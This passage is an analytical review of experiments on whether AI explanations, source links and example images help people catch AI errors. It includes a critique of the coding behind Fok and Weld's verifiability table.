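Fok and Weld give two examples. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted biography. Highlighted praise is not enough to confirm that a film review is positive, because the rest of the review matters too.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how sources affect people who mostly did not know the answers. They wrote two-choice questions from facts in two National Geographic Kids books and kept 12 that fewer than half of 50 people had answered correctly. In August 2024, 308 other people each answered eight of these questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. The AI gave its answer alone, with a written explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

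| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected (error detection) | d′ (discrimination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | −0.33 |
| Written explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | −0.17 |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 0.10 |

The d′ values are calculated from the two published rates. A negative value means people accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, which is unsurprising for questions chosen because most people get them wrong.

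Written explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and this difference in effect was significant (p = 0.002). These results are better evidence against the stronger version of the claim than the maze results are, because the questions were about animals, geography and the human body, which people can know a great deal about. Participants who mostly lacked the relevant facts detected ten percentage points more errors when the system showed them where to look.

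The gain was modest because most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. Across the two conditions with links, people who opened one detected 37.0% of wrong answers and people who didn't detected 24.2%, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. If the people who opened links would otherwise have detected 19.5%, they account for a little over half of the total gain. The rest came from people who had links but didn't open them, and may be due to chance. People who open links may also be more careful to begin with.

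Even among participants who opened a link, 63% accepted the wrong answer. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but participants had to find the relevant passage on one of three web pages, and those who opened links spent about twice as long on the question. The sentence in Fok and Weld's example is already on the screen, whereas a link to a whole page is more like the written directions through a maze, which contain all the information but take work to use.

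In an earlier part of the study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square had twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until the sources exposed the mistake. Someone who plays Go could have caught the error without the sources.

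People still need some judgement about which sources to trust. Kim and colleagues used accurate sources, but they cite research that found unsupported statements and inaccurate citations in popular AI search engines.

Contradictions within an explanation should be easier to spot. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers can notice the problem by doing the arithmetic, without knowing any geography. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002).

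People rejected about 30% of wrong answers when the explanation itself showed that the answer was wrong, compared with 26.8% when there was no written explanation, averaging the conditions with and without links. The contradictory explanations therefore avoided the harm that consistent ones did, but otherwise helped little. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions, since the texts were short and needed no special knowledge, so inattention is the likelier obstacle. However, only three explanations were contradictory, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

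### Comparing pictures

Benedikt Leichtmann and colleagues ran two mushroom experiments, including the one with 501 people described earlier. In the other, from 2023, people who saw explanations made better decisions than people who did not, and knowledge of mushrooms had no effect on performance. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the claim about domain knowledge.

If few participants knew much about mushrooms, their knowledge may have varied too little for the researchers to detect an effect. Knowledge could also have had opposite effects in people with and without explanations, and these could have cancelled out in the average, though that seems unlikely. A simpler interpretation is that the explanations gave beginners enough information to check the predictions.

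Similar example images may have helped most in the experiment with 501 people because they supply knowledge the viewer lacks. A map that colours a mushroom's stem shows where the classifier found its evidence, but the viewer still has to know what the stem should look like, which a labelled photograph shows. For example, with the butterfly species in Han and colleagues' experiment, someone who had missed the lesson could compare a viceroy with several labelled monarchs and notice that only the viceroy has a line across each hindwing.

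The viewer might also notice differences that don't matter, such as a torn wing or a darker background. Experts learn which ones to ignore. Comparison also fails when the examples share the feature that misled the model, as with the looped 2.

In medical imaging, comparing examples seems to help people who already know a great deal. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that example-based explanations, in which it includes counterfactual explanations, had the most consistently positive results, in 11 studies. The study it rates strongest of these, with 118 participants, measured trust and satisfaction among other things, but people can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them catch errors. A smaller experiment with 16 readers found that showing similar cases improved accuracy, particularly for specialists. If that result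 holds up, domain knowledge can make even a comparison of pictures more useful, as the weaker version of the claim predicts.

### Fok and Weld's table

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results, each for one task in one study. For each result, they record whether the explanation let people verify the AI's prediction and whether people and the AI together did better than either alone (complementary performance). They star three results where people and the AI also achieved this when people saw only the AI's predictions and confidence.

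| | Complementary performance | Starred | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded as verifiable | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coded as not verifiable | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes are the mazes, quiz questions, factual questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions for which people could interact with the AI. If Fok and Weld had picked five results at random to code as verifiable, the chance of picking exactly these five would have been about 1 in 119,000. Luck is therefore not a serious explanation of the pattern, but hindsight might be. Fok and Weld knew how each study had turned out, and they do not describe a coding procedure or mention a second person who coded the studies independently. If success influenced what they counted as verifiable, the table would show a perfect relationship whether or not the theory was true.

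The risk is smaller for some entries than for others. All 21 displays of feature importance, image maps or nearest neighbours are coded as not verifiable, which leaves little room for case-by-case judgement. Whether a path crosses a wall is also easy to decide without knowing the results. The seven written rationales are harder to code. Fok and Weld code four as verifiable, and all four succeeded. Of the three they code as not verifiable, two failed and one has a star. Dividing seven entries correctly by chance would happen once in 35 attempts, which is far less impressive than once in 119,000.

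Two of those seven studies, Parrish and colleagues (2022) and Bowman and colleagues (2022), are particularly similar. Both used multiple-choice questions, which the table describes as "long document" in the first study and "long form" in the second, and both gave people written rationales. Fok and Weld code the first, which failed, as not verifiable and the second, which succeeded, as verifiable. They may have a good reason, since only the second let people interact with the AI, and users who can ask questions can challenge the weakest part of an argument. But without a rule stated in advance, a reader cannot tell whether Fok and Weld would have coded the studies differently if the results had been reversed.

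Complementary performance also depends on how far the AI outperforms people. The apartment-price model was so far ahead that a study using it would probably not have found complementary performance with any explanation. The evidence from the maze experiments is also incomplete. Highlighted paths improved accuracy in the largest mazes compared with recommendations alone, but the experiments had no group that attempted the test mazes without an AI. The conclusion that people did better with the AI than alone therefore relies on the pilot tests.

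Studies published after the table avoid the problem of hindsight. Fok and Weld code written rationales for LSAT questions as not verifiable, based on Bansal and colleagues' experiment, so a reader of the table in 2023 would have expected the 2026 experiment to fail. Instead, students with the language model's explanations beat the AI by 12.5 points. No group worked alone, so complementary performance is likely but not certain. An explanation of every option may be verifiable even if an explanation of one is not, which agrees with Fok and Weld's conjecture about the three exits. But if anyone can recode an explanation after it succeeds, no result could count against the theory.

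The result for sources in Kim and colleagues' study is less clear. The reasoning in the Einstein example implies that an accurate source should make a factual answer verifiable. With links alone, people answered 52.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for the AI and less than half for people in the pilot. This technically meets the definition of complementary performance, but the 2.6-point gain over the AI is only slightly more than the standard error. Most participants never opened a link, so the result fits the theory better if verifiability includes the effort of checking, as Fok and Weld intend.

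Researchers could make the theory testable by measuring verifiability separately. They could pay one group of people well to check each explanation, then record how well those people tell right predictions from wrong ones. They could then use those scores to predict how much the same explanations would help a second group working under ordinary conditions.

Such a test would also have to specify who does the checking. Fok and Weld say that verifiability depends partly on the person, but their table gives each task and explanation a single code. Both of Wang and Yin's tasks are coded as not verifiable, although explanations had more of the desired effects on the familiar one. Quiz questions are coded as verifiable, although checking the argument about boron and fluorine required some chemistry. Coding every entry twice, once for someone who knows the subject and once for someone who doesn't,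 would show how much the pattern depends on domain knowledge. The two codes would be the same for a maze but might well differ for a quiz question.
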